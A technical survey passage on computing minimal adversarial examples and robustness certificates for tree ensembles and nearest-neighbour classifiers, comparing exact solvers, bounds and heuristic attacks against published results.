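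The number of trees is a poor predictor of how hard it is to find a minimal adversarial example. Kantchelian and colleagues solved the full minimisation problem for 100 test images on an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4. They then trained a second ensemble of 1,000 trees, adding new adversarial examples to the training data in every round. For this hardened model, the solver was still creating new sub-problems after a day on a six-core processor. They instead started the solver from an example found by a heuristic attack and took its best solution after an hour, which is only an upper bound on the minimal distance.

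The hardened trees had depth 6, so each could have four times as many leaves. Robustness itself may also have contributed, because more thresholds fall within a larger minimal distance, so the solver has to rule out more combinations.

Gerlach and colleagues measured the effect of ensemble size more systematically. They trained random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9, and solved the MILP with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core. The solving time rose steeply with both depth and the number of trees. Using a tenth as many trees cut the time by a factor of 10 to more than 1,000. Gerlach and colleagues say the time grows exponentially "or with some large polynomial", but they tested only five values each for depth and number of trees, which is too few to distinguish the two.

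A second experiment compared training methods on six datasets. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, and random forests usually took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees. However, each method had its own tuned depth and number of trees, so the difference may partly reflect the size of the ensembles.

Gerlach and colleagues recommend two robust training methods for random forests, but the resulting models took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train. Tuning for robustness requires training and verifying a model for each candidate setting. They verified only a small sample of inputs during tuning.

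### Ensembles trained for fast verification

We can train an ensemble that is easy to verify, instead of looking for a faster solver. Calzavara and colleagues do this by keeping different trees' thresholds on the same feature more than 2r apart, as described earlier. They call such an ensemble large-spread for radius r.

Two thresholds within r of the input are at most 2r apart, so attacks on different trees use different features, and we can combine them without conflict.

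In the example, the thresholds on feature 1 are 0.3 apart and those on feature 2 are 0.45 apart, so the ensemble is large-spread for every radius below 0.15. At radius 0.14, no perturbation changes tree A's output, and tree B's lowest output is −0.6, so the worst-case margin is exactly 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. At radius 0.20, tree A's lowest output is −1 and tree B's is −0.6, but reaching the first requires raising feature 1 and reaching the second requires lowering it. The true worst-case margin is therefore −0.8, not their sum, −1.6.

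Calzavara and colleagues use ensembles in which each tree casts one vote and the majority decides. To test a radius, they

1. compute the minimal distance for each tree separately,
2. sort these distances,
3. take the smallest ones, just enough to form a majority, and combine them.

The combined distance is the sum of the individual trees' distances under L1, the square root of the sum of their squares under L2, and the largest of them under L-infinity. Suppose five trees all vote correctly, and their minimal L1 distances are 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.09 and infinity. The attacker has to change three votes, and the three smallest distances add up to 0.09. If the combined distance is at most r, it is the minimal distance for the whole ensemble. Otherwise, the method certifies radius r. For m trees with N nodes in total, this takes O(N + m log m) time.

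The condition is much stricter for the L0 distance: different trees must not share any features, because a changed feature can take any value and cross every threshold.

Ordinary training does not produce such ensembles. In the random forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained, every pair of trees broke the condition, so selecting compatible trees from a trained forest would not work. Their method instead adds one tree at a time, choosing the one that conflicts with the current ensemble on the fewest features, and then pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts. If conflicts remain after a set number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, dividing the features into groups and training a separate set of trees on each group can help.

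Moving thresholds reduces accuracy. The table compares ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees of depth up to 6, at the largest L-infinity radius in each experiment.

| Dataset | Radius | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust test error, ordinary | Robust test error, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 28–38% | 6% |
| T-shirts or dresses | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 48–50% | 11% |
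| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 19% | 18% |

The ranges are for inputs that SILVA, a complete verifier for ordinary forests, could not settle within a second.

Calzavara and colleagues consider the loss acceptable, which is fair for the images but less convincing for malware and spam. Ordinary forests of 25 trees with a depth of at most 4 reached 88% on malware and 90% on spam, and SILVA settled every input for them within the same time limit. Someone who mainly wants exact answers could therefore use a smaller forest, although they were less robust, with robust test errors of 17% and 22%.

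However, verifying the large-spread forest took only 129 seconds for the whole test set of 2s and 6s. With a limit of two minutes per image, SILVA spent more than six hours on the ordinary forest and left 168 images unsettled. Raising the limit to ten minutes settled only two more.

The radii in these experiments are small. Andriushchenko and Hein used a radius of 0.3 on the same digits. At that radius, thresholds from different trees would have to be more than 0.6 apart. Since pixel values range from 0 to 1, at most two trees could use any one pixel.

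Calzavara and colleagues later extended the method to boosted ensembles, such as those trained with LightGBM. For these ensembles, using the L1 or L2 distance leads back to the knapsack problem.

### SAT, SMT and constraint solvers

Other general-purpose solvers can replace the MILP solver. An SMT solver decides whether a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic has a solution. For tree A, the formula contains a nested expression: if feature 1 is below 0.6, then (if feature 2 is below 0.45, then −0.2, else 1), else −1. We add the expressions for all trees, require the sum to be zero or negative, and limit the change to each feature. A solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that there is no solution certifies that no adversarial example exists within those limits.

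*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) uses this encoding with the solver Z3 to check whether models that predict earthquake ground movement satisfy physical rules. Z3 handles exact fractions and strict inequalities, so it needs no guard value. The paper also cites a framework that combines MILP and SMT and handles ensembles of 800 trees, but for the related problem of sensitivity to particular features.

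Research on counterfactual explanations has produced solvers for the minimal distance itself. A counterfactual explanation tells someone, such as a rejected loan applicant, the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Finding this change is the same problem as finding a minimal adversarial example, apart from restrictions on which changes are realistic.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) introduces the first formulation of this problem for constraint programming, a method that searches over variables with a limited set of values. It compares this formulation with MILP, SAT and MaxSAT solvers on ten datasets.

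A MaxSAT solver uses only Boolean variables. It must satisfy every compulsory clause, and it minimizes the total penalty for the optional clauses it violates. In the example, the ordering constraint becomes the compulsory clause "not p₁ or p₂". The L1 distance, in units of 0.01, becomes four optional clauses: "not p₁" with a penalty of 10, "p₂" with 20, "not q₁" with 15, and "q₂" with 30.

The requirement that the label must change is harder to express in this form. For forests that predict by majority vote, counting trees is enough, and Raevskaya and Lehtonen's 2025 formulation covered only such forests. Boosted trees need a weighted sum of leaf outputs, which *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* adds.

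## Bounds and heuristic attacks for tree ensembles, checked against exact answers

If an exact solver needs hours for one input, we can still bound the minimal distance from below with a certificate and from above with a heuristic attack, both of which take seconds or less. On models that exact solvers can handle, we can measure how far each bound is from the exact distance.

### Adding up each tree's worst case

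The simplest certificate extends the stump-by-stump sum to deeper trees. Andriushchenko and Hein find each tree's lowest output within the radius and add these outputs, visiting each leaf at most once. A positive sum certifies the radius.

The sum can be far too low when the trees' worst cases contradict each other. Take two trees and the input (0.4, 0.4) with true label +1:

| | Outputs −1 if | Outputs +1.5 |
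|---|---|---|
| **Tree A** | feature 1 is at least 0.5 and feature 2 is below 0.5 | otherwise |
| **Tree B** | feature 1 is below 0.5 and feature 2 is at least 0.5 | otherwise |

The margin is 3. Within an L-infinity radius of 0.2, both features can range from 0.2 to 0.6. Tree A outputs −1 at (0.5, 0.4), and tree B outputs −1 at (0.4, 0.5), so the tree-wise sum is −2. But tree A outputs −1 only if feature 1 is at least 0.5, and tree B only if it is below 0.5, so at most one of them can output −1. The true worst-case margin is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

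The same holds at every radius, so this input has no adversarial example. The tree-wise sum certifies only radii below 0.1, where neither feature can reach its threshold.

Under the L1 and L2 distances the sum has a second weakness, because it lets each tree spend the attacker's whole budget again.

The bound is much faster to compute than the exact answer. For boosted trees that Andriushchenko and Hein trained for robustness on all ten handwritten digits, computing the bound for all 10,000 test images took 4.6 seconds, while the MILP took 5.5 days. The upper bound on robust test error was 15.8%, and the exact value was 12.5%.

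### Merging trees into groups

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, tighten the bound by checking which leaves are compatible. They build a graph with one node for each leaf that an input within the radius can reach, and connect two leaves of different trees if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of nodes in which every two are connected. Boxes that overlap pairwise share a common region, and the L-infinity ball is itself a box, so for any clique with one leaf from every tree, some input within the radius reaches all of its leaves.

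For the two trees above, only four of the nine pairs of leaves overlap:

| | B: both features below 0.5 (+1.5) | B: feature 1 below 0.5, feature 2 at least 0.5 (−1) | B: feature 1 at least 0.5 (+1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: feature 1 below 0.5 (+1.5)** | 3 | 0.5 | no overlap |
| **A: feature 1 at least 0.5, feature 2 below 0.5 (−1)** | no overlap | no overlap | 0.5 |
| **A: both features at least 0.5 (+1.5)** | no overlap | no overlap | 3 |

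The lowest entry is 0.5, which is the exact worst-case margin.

Listing every clique is exact for any ensemble, but for K trees with n leaves each and d features it can take time of the order of n^K or (2Kn)^d, whichever is smaller. The practical version therefore stops early:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for example pairs.
2. In each group, list all combinations of overlapping leaves. Each combination has a box, which is the intersection of its leaves' boxes, and a value, which is the sum of their outputs.
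3. Treat each group as one large tree whose leaves are these combinations.
4. Add up the groups' lowest values to get a bound, or go back to step 1 and merge the groups further.

With four trees A, B, C and D, merging A with B and C with D removes the contradictions within each pair but not those between A and C. A second round would remove these too and give the exact answer. Each round keeps the bound valid and never loosens it, but the number of combinations may grow exponentially.

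Chen and colleagues turn certificates into a distance by running ten steps of bisection and keeping the largest certified radius. If the bound fails to certify a safe radius, the search moves to smaller radii, so the result may be too low but never too high.

They compared this lower bound with the exact minimal distance on five datasets, over the same number of inputs. For normally trained boosted trees, the average bound was 66% to 99% of the average exact distance. For robustly trained ones, it was 73% to 100%, and no group contained more than nine trees.

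The other four models were slow to solve exactly, so Chen and colleagues averaged the exact distances over 50 inputs and the bounds over 500, which makes the ratios for these models less reliable. On the ten digits, for instance, both averages were 0.011, which suggests that the bound equals the exact distance. When Zhang and colleagues later measured the same normally trained model, the bound was again 0.011 but the exact distance was 0.014.

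Chen and colleagues also tried the more obvious shortcut of solving the MILP without requiring any variable to be a whole number. This gave much weaker bounds and saved little time. For normally trained trees on HIGGS, a large particle-physics dataset, the shortcut took 50 minutes per input and gave an average distance of 0.00035. The full MILP took 68 minutes and gave 0.0028. The clique method reached 0.0022 in 1.3 seconds.

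### Searching the most promising combinations first

Merging uses most of its computation on combinations that could never lower the margin enough to matter. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, which avoids this by choosing leaves one tree at a time and always extending the most promising partial choice.

Each partial choice has an estimate made of two parts. The first is the sum of the outputs of the leaves chosen so far. The second adds, for every remaining tree, the lowest output among the leaves that still overlap the current box. The remaining trees may contradict each other, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. For the two-tree example, the search begins like this:

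| Leaf chosen in tree A | Output so far | Lowest compatible output of tree B | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 0 | −1 (and −1 for tree A) | −2 |
| feature 1 below 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| feature 1 at least 0.5, feature 2 below 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| both features at least 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The first row is the tree-wise bound. One step replaces it with the three rows below. Their lowest estimate, 0.5, is positive, so the search certifies the radius before completing any combination.

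In a larger ensemble, the lowest estimate on the list is always a valid bound on the worst-case margin, and it rises as the search continues. Once the choice with the lowest estimate is complete, its value is the exact margin.

If the search stopped early, it would give only a certificate or nothing, so Veritas also looks for actual inputs. It multiplies the second part of the estimate by a factor below 1, which favours nearly complete choices, and raises the factor step by step. Every completed choice is a real input, and its score bounds the worst-case margin from the other side. Devos and colleagues add that this score is within that factor of the optimum. This is true if all leaf outputs are non-negative, but it can fail for boosted trees, which usually have negative ones too.

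Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on boosted trees for the ten digits, with 50 trees of depth 5 per digit. In 1,260 cases, they looked for the nearest image with a particular wrong label, allowing ten seconds for each radius. Veritas proved the distance optimal in 99% of cases. It didn't have to close the gap between its upper and lower bounds completely, because pixel values are whole numbers, so an adversarial example just above an integer and a certificate just below it determine the distance. Its lower bound was higher than the clique method's in 15.5% of cases and equal in the rest.

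Problems that are not confined to a small region around one input are harder. Devos and colleagues generated 2,160 random problems for each of four datasets, with up to 500 trees, and stopped after 30 seconds. On three datasets, the gap between Veritas's upper and lower bounds was at most half the upper bound in over 95% of problems, but on HIGGS this was true of only 69%.

### The cube attack

Andriushchenko and Hein's cube attack looks for an adversarial example within a fixed L-infinity radius r and needs only the model's score:

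1. Start at the original input.
2. Select each feature with probability one half, and move the selected features up or down by 2r at random.
3. Pull every feature that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Keep the new input if its margin is lower, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

A move of 2r takes a feature from one end of its range to the other, so the attack tries only the two ends and the original value. For a feature at 0.4 and a radius of 0.2, it tries 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The attack can't find a wrong label that requires a value between 0.45 and 0.55.

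Andriushchenko and Hein think such cases are rare because the radii are small. Random search can still fail on very simple models. For one of their diabetes ensembles, which is a single tree of depth 4, the attack gave a robust test error of 45.5%. The exact value is 46.8%, so the attack missed adversarial examples for two of the 154 test inputs. Measuring the distance from each input to the tree's leaves, of which there are at most 16, would have found both.

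### The leaf-tuple attack

Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that uses the structure of the trees. It starts from a distant adversarial example and moves closer by changing one tree's leaf at a time:

1. Add random noise to the original input until the label changes. Then use bisection along the straight line back to the original input to find a closer point with the wrong label.
2. Look up the leaf that this point reaches in each tree, and move to the point nearest to the original input at which every tree still reaches the same leaf.
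3. List the trees that prevent the point from moving any closer, which are those whose current leaf has an edge there.
4. For each of these trees, find all other leaves that overlap the current leaves of the remaining trees.
5. Among the swaps that keep the wrong label, make the one that leads closest to the original input, and return to step 3. Stop if no swap leads closer.

Each swap changes the score by the difference between two leaf outputs, so the attack doesn't have to rerun the whole ensemble. On the ten digits, it evaluated about 370 swaps per round and stopped after about 160 rounds.

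The attack can stop too early, as it can in the MILP example from the previous section, where the input was (0.40, 0.60) and the minimal L-infinity distance was 0.15. If the noise produces (0.65, 0.99), bisection leads to about (0.60, 0.91), which reaches leaves a₃ and b₃. The nearest point to the input with these leaves is (0.60, 0.90), at a distance of 0.30. Swapping b₃ for b₂ keeps the wrong label and reduces the distance to 0.20. Now only a₃ prevents the point from moving closer, but swapping it for a₁ or a₂ restores the correct label. The attack therefore stops at 0.20, a third more than the minimal distance, because the minimal example needs a₁ and b₁, and reaching them from a₃ and b₂ would require changing both leaves at once.

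Zhang and colleagues therefore repeat the attack from 20 random starting points and return the best result. In this example, about a third of the starts lead to the closer region, so at least one of the 20 would almost certainly reach it. When a run stops, the attack tries up to 300 random changes, each to a few features, and resumes if one of them gives a closer adversarial example.

When the attack stops, there is also no combination of closer swaps, each possible by itself, that gives a closer adversarial example. If there were, the swap in it that helps the attacker most would keep the wrong label by itself, so the attack would already have made it.

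### Distances and times compared with the optimum

Zhang and colleagues ran both attacks on the models of Chen and colleagues and computed the exact distances with the MILP. The table shows average L-infinity distances for normally trained boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Clique bound | Exact distance | Leaf-tuple attack | Cube attack | Leaf-tuple time per input | MILP time per input |
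|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.530 | 1 ms | 13 ms |
| diabetes | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.080 | 2 ms | 84 ms |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.143 | 0.22 s | 29 s |
| Handwritten digits, ten labels | 0.011 | 0.014* | 0.029 | 0.056 | 0.24 s | 6 min |
| Clothing, ten labels | 0.012 | 0.013* | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.37 s | 15 min |
| Forest cover types | 0.021 | 0.028* | 0.032 | 0.036 | 38 ms | 10 min |
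| HIGGS | 0.002 | 0.004* | 0.004 | 0.005 | 36 ms | 52 min |

\* Average over 50 inputs. The other averages cover 500 inputs or the whole test set.

The leaf-tuple attack found closer adversarial examples than the cube attack on every dataset. Its distances were within about 15% of the optimum on the tabular data, but 1.5 to 2.2 times the optimum on the images. The result on HIGGS looks perfect partly because of rounding. A printed 0.004 can stand for anything from 0.0035 to 0.0045, so the attack's distance could be almost 30% above the optimum. Zhang and colleagues also compared the leaves reached by the attack's result and by the optimum, with the random changes at the end of the attack switched off. For the median input on HIGGS, the leaves differed in 23 of 300 trees.

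Random forests were easier than boosted trees. The attack's average L2 distance was at most 7% above the optimum on all nine datasets. The MILP was also faster. For the digits 2 and 6, it found the minimal L-infinity distance in 0.3 seconds for a random forest and 29 seconds for boosted trees, both with 1,000 trees of depth 4.

The lower bounds are much weaker under the L2 distance. For the boosted trees that separate 2s from 6s, the exact L2 distance averaged 0.183 and the attack's averaged 0.245, but an extension of the clique method by Wang and colleagues guaranteed only 0.058. The L2 distance is never smaller than the L-infinity distance for the same change, so the L-infinity bound of 0.053 is also a valid L2 bound, and it is nearly as high. Such a weak L2 bound is expected if each group of trees can use the whole perturbation budget separately.

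### Attacks that ignore the trees

Many studies attack tree ensembles with general methods that only query the model. HopSkipJump, for example, starts from an input with the wrong label and moves along the boundary between the labels towards the original. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its average L-infinity distance was 0.117 on the ten digits, about eight times the exact value. On a web spam dataset, its average was 0.023 and the exact value was 0.0008, so the attack overstated the model's robustness almost thirtyfold.

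*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) runs HopSkipJump and two other general attacks, Square Attack and ZOO, on random forests and boosted trees that detect phishing and network intrusions. ZOO estimates a gradient from small changes to the input, but inside a box these changes don't affect the model's output. A high robustness score under ZOO may therefore mean only that the attack failed. One model's robustness score under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after it was retrained on examples from Square Attack to make it more robust.

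For boosted trees on the intrusion data, the same retraining raised the scores under all three attacks, by 0.045 to 0.081. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* takes this as a sign that the model has really become more robust. Agreement among three attacks is better evidence than a result from one, but all three could be missing the same nearby adversarial examples. Exact distances for even 50 inputs would be a stronger test.

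Work on verification has continued. Gerlach and colleagues cite a 2024 verifier for tree ensembles by Matsunaga and Yoshimura, and *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (2025) cites a verifier by Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues that checks an ensemble's sensitivity.

### Why the gap depends on training

Andriushchenko and Hein measured robust test error with the cube attack, the MILP and the tree-wise bound on the same models. These are their results for boosted trees of depth 4, in percent:

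| Dataset | Normal: attack | Normal: exact | Normal: bound | Robust: attack | Robust: exact | Robust: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 59.1 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals or sneakers | 84.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| breast-cancer | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| diabetes | 51.3 | 55.2 | 61.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
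| Speed limit 100 or roadworks | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 | 31.1 | 31.4 | 32.6 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

For the normally trained model on 1s and 5s, the attack missed about 640 vulnerable images out of 2,027, and the bound failed to certify about 110 safe ones. Without the exact answer, we would know only that the error lies between 59% and 96%. For the robust model, the attack and the bound settle the matter almost by themselves. (The perfect agreement on normally trained 2s and 6s is surprising, since the attack fell short by 4.5 points at depth 2 and by 17 at depth 8. It may be a copying error.)

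Part of the difference arises because an attack can't miss more than 1.3% of inputs if only 1.3% are vulnerable or misclassified. But the attack also found a larger share of those inputs, with all of them found to the printed precision, compared with about two thirds for the normal model.

The positions of the thresholds probably explain much of the rest. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1. Robust training for 2s and 6s put almost all thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves such a pixel across one. Normal training put most thresholds very close to 0 or 1, so the same change crosses many of them. When more leaves are reachable, the trees' worst cases more often require incompatible pixel values, which weakens the bound. The attack also has far more combinations to search, and it changes about half of the 784 pixels at every step, so an improvement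 in one place easily comes with a loss in another.

Robust training also improves the bound directly. Andriushchenko and Hein's method minimises a loss computed from the tree-wise sum, so it penalises an ensemble whose sum is too low even if the ensemble is safe. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues saw a similar effect in models from an older training method that doesn't use the bound. For 2s and 6s, the clique bound and the leaf-tuple attack placed the average minimal distance between 0.053 and 0.097 after normal training, and between 0.311 and 0.331 after robust training. But on the forest and HIGGS data, the upper end stayed about 1.5 and 2 times the lower end, respectively.

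The results were different for a third set of models, which Andriushchenko and Hein trained on a mixture of ordinary inputs and adversarial examples from the cube attack. The tree-wise bound was nearly exact for these models, partly because many of them had only a few trees. The attack did worse, putting the robust test error on breast-cancer at 19.7% when the exact value was 27.0%.

Too few attack steps may have contributed. Andriushchenko and Hein ran 20 steps after adding each tree and continued from the previous result, so the three-tree breast-cancer ensemble was attacked for only about 60 steps. But the model that tells speed-limit signs from roadworks signs had 40 trees, and the attack still found an error of only 5.7% when the exact value was 8.4%. Training had made these models resistant to the examples that the cube attack finds, but other adversarial examples remained. The attack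 made the traffic-sign model look slightly more robust than the normally trained one, with an error of 5.7% against 5.8%, but its exact error was higher, at 8.4% against 6.0%.

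## Nearest-neighbour and other non-neural classifiers

Exact answers for tree ensembles are possible because thresholds divide the input space into boxes. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) covers the more general case of any classifier that divides the space into convex regions with flat sides, with or without thresholds, and gives each region a single label. To find the minimal adversarial example, we compute the point nearest the input in every region with a wrong label and keep the closest one.

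For s regions with at most m linear inequalities each, this takes time s times a polynomial in m and the number of features, under the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances. The difficulty therefore depends mainly on the number of regions.

| Classifier | Regions | Inequalities per region |
|---|---|---|
| One tree with L leaves and depth D | L | up to D |
| T such trees added up | up to L^T | up to D·T |
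| Nearest neighbour, n training points | n | n − 1 |
| k nearest neighbours, n training points | up to n! / (k!·(n − k)!) | k·(n − k) |

### One nearest neighbour

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each input the label of the closest training point, usually measured by L2 distance. An input x is at least as close to training point q as to training point p when ‖x − q‖² ≤ ‖x − p‖². If we expand both sides, ‖x‖² cancels, which leaves

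2(q − p)·x ≥ ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This is a linear inequality in x. In the plane, it describes one side of the line halfway between p and q. The region belonging to q, called its Voronoi cell, consists of the inputs that satisfy one such inequality for every other training point.

Suppose there are three training points: (2, 9) and (6, −3) with label +1, and (6, 9) with label −1. The input (0, 0) has true label +1, and the classifier gets it right because (6, −3) is the closest training point. To change the label, the attacker must get at least as close to (6, 9) as to both of the others:

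- comparing (6, 9) with (2, 9) gives 8x₁ ≥ 32, so x₁ ≥ 4;
- comparing (6, 9) with (6, −3) gives 24x₂ ≥ 72, so x₂ ≥ 3.

The nearest point that satisfies both is (4, 3), at a distance of 5. This point is equally far from all three training points, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the distance is attained. The two lines can have any slope in general, and are parallel to the axes here only because of the numbers chosen.

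On the straight line towards (6, 9), the label changes only at (4, 6), at a distance of about 7.2, so searching along that line misses this example. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that an earlier paper wrongly claimed the minimal example always lies on such a line, and that the resulting error can be arbitrarily large.

Minimising the squared L2 distance under linear inequalities is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. We solve one for each training point q whose label differs from the input's correct label, and keep the smallest distance. Wang and colleagues compare q only with the training points that have the correct label. Inequalities comparing q with other wrong-label points are unnecessary, because an input closer to q than to every correct-label point is misclassified even if another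 wrong-label point is closer still. If the perturbation is measured in L1 or L-infinity distance instead, the programs are linear.

### Certificates and skipped programs

To certify that no point of the region is closer than 5, we can add up its inequalities with weights of our choice. As long as no weight is negative, every point in the region satisfies the sum, so the whole region lies on the far side of one straight line. The closed form for linear classifiers then gives the distance to that line:

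| Weight on x₁ ≥ 4 | Weight on x₂ ≥ 3 | Sum | Certified distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x₁ ≥ 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 7 | 4.95 |
| 4 | 3 | 4x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 25 | 5 |

Finding the best weights is the dual problem. For these quadratic programs, the best weights give a lower bound equal to the distance of the minimal adversarial example. Any other choice of weights still gives a valid lower bound. Certifying the classifier requires weights for every training point whose class differs from the input's, and the smallest of the resulting bounds holds for the whole classifier.

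These bounds also let us skip most of the programs. Suppose a fourth training point, (12, −6), also has label −1. The line halfway between it and (6, −3) is about 10.1 from the input. We already have an adversarial example at a distance of 5, so we can skip the new point's program.

Wang and colleagues start with the closest training points from other classes, because these tend to give close adversarial examples early. On the MNIST handwritten digits, this sorting reduced the average number of programs left to solve per test image from 25.5 to 2.5, out of about 54,000.

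They compared the results with several attacks on 100 correctly classified images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing:

| Method | Average L2 distance, digits | Average L2 distance, clothing | Total time, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate using one inequality per program | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 s |
| Exact | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 s |
| Only the ten closest programs | 1.491 | 1.128 | 108 s |
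| Gradient attack on a smoothed classifier | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 s |
| Best of ten straight lines | 1.755 | 1.413 | 512 s |

The exact method took about a third as long as the straight-line attack. Solving only ten programs gave the same averages, but without the bounds on the other programs we would not know that these were optimal.

At an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the robust test error on the digits was exactly 27.1%. For a neural network, an attack showed that the error was at least 81.7%, and the verifier could not certify any images. This is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because the network that Andriushchenko and Hein cite did far better at three times the radius.

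### More than one neighbour

With k neighbours, the classifier takes a vote among the k training points closest to the input. Each set of k training points has its own region, made up of the inputs that are closer to those k points than to any others. The regions are still convex, but with 60,000 training points and k = 3 there are about 36 trillion sets. Most of these sets are not the three nearest points of any input, but ruling them out also takes computation.

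A lower bound still takes little computation. If k = 3 and there are two labels, the attacker needs at least two wrongly labelled points among the three nearest. Each of these must be closer than every correctly labelled point except possibly one. For each wrongly labelled point, we therefore take the second-largest distance from the input to the halfway lines between that point and the correctly labelled points. The second-smallest of these values is the lower bound.

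Wang and colleagues tested this on 0s and 8s, together with an attack that solves a few promising programs. For k = 1, the average minimal L2 distance was between 2.27 and 2.49. For k = 9, it was between 2.18 and 3.79. They call the bounds reasonably tight, but that overstates the result for k = 9, where the upper bound is 73% above the lower one. The lower bound falls as k grows while the upper bound rises, so these results don't show whether more neighbours make the classifier more robust.

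Yang and colleagues search only the regions that contain one of the 50 closest training points with a different label. For k = 1, they compared this shortcut with the exact L-infinity distance. The distances it found were at most about 4% too high on average on each of nine datasets, while those from the best earlier attack were 1.2 to 2.8 times the exact distance. For k = 3, they had no exact distances for comparison, but the shortcut beat the earlier attacks on all nine datasets, by 5% to 60%. They also argue that every region searched this way has a wrong label. This can fail for k above 1, because the other neighbours may outvote the training point, so an implementation has to check each region's label.

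GeoAdEx, the algorithm introduced in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020), searches outwards from the input instead:

1. Find the region that contains the input, and put its walls in a queue sorted by their distance from the input.
2. Remove the nearest wall from the queue and look at the region behind it.
3. If that region has a wrong label, stop. The distance to the wall is the minimal distance.
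4. Otherwise, add the new region's walls to the queue and return to step 2.

The search is exact because the straight line from the input to the nearest adversarial example crosses only regions with the correct label before reaching the example, and each wall it crosses is closer to the input than the example is. The search therefore opens all of these walls before any wall farther away than the example. If it stops early, the distance to the last wall removed is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

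Crossing a wall between regions replaces one of the k nearest training points with another. In high dimensions there are too many possible replacements to check, so the practical version considers only about 20 and stops after 100 seconds per input. It can miss a region, so the example it returns is not guaranteed to be minimal. If it runs out of time, it returns the example it started from, which comes from the gradient-based attack in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020).

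GeoAdEx found distances up to 25% smaller than earlier attacks, but it was the slowest method on six of seven datasets. The printed running times are identical for k = 3, 5 and 7, so some are probably copying errors. For k = 1, where exact versions of three methods exist, the quadratic programs of Wang and colleagues were the fastest on all seven datasets.

### Searching a graph of discrete inputs

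Many inputs can change only in discrete steps. The owner of a Twitter bot, for example, can post one more reply or stop using an app. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the possible inputs as a graph. Each edge is a change the attacker can make and has a cost. The minimal adversarial example is the wrongly labelled input that the attacker can reach at the lowest total cost.

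They find it with A*, a standard algorithm that searches the same way Veritas does. A* adds the cost so far to an estimate of the remaining cost and always continues from the input with the lowest total. The estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining cost.

Take the earlier linear classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5 and the input (0.5, 0.6), and let each step change one feature by 0.1 at a cost of 0.1. The estimate is the minimal L1 distance when features can take any value, which is the score divided by 4. These are some of the inputs the search reaches:

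| Change so far | Score | Cost so far | Estimated remaining cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.4 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| feature 2 down by 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| feature 1 down by 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| feature 2 down by 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 |

The last row is an adversarial example, but when the search first reaches it, the input in the third row is still waiting with a lower total. The search can stop only when an adversarial example has the lowest total of all waiting inputs. That example provably has the lowest cost, because any other route to an adversarial example passes through a waiting input, and that input's total is at most the cost of the whole route. Here the search expands seven inputs, compared with 25 without an estimate.

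Any certificate for continuous inputs can serve as an admissible estimate, provided that each step costs at least as much as the distance it covers. The steps of a route then cost at least the straight-line distance between its ends, and restricting the attacker to discrete inputs can only raise the minimal distance. (Kulynych and colleagues' table of search algorithms leaves out the cost of all but the latest step. Taken literally, that would void the guarantee.)

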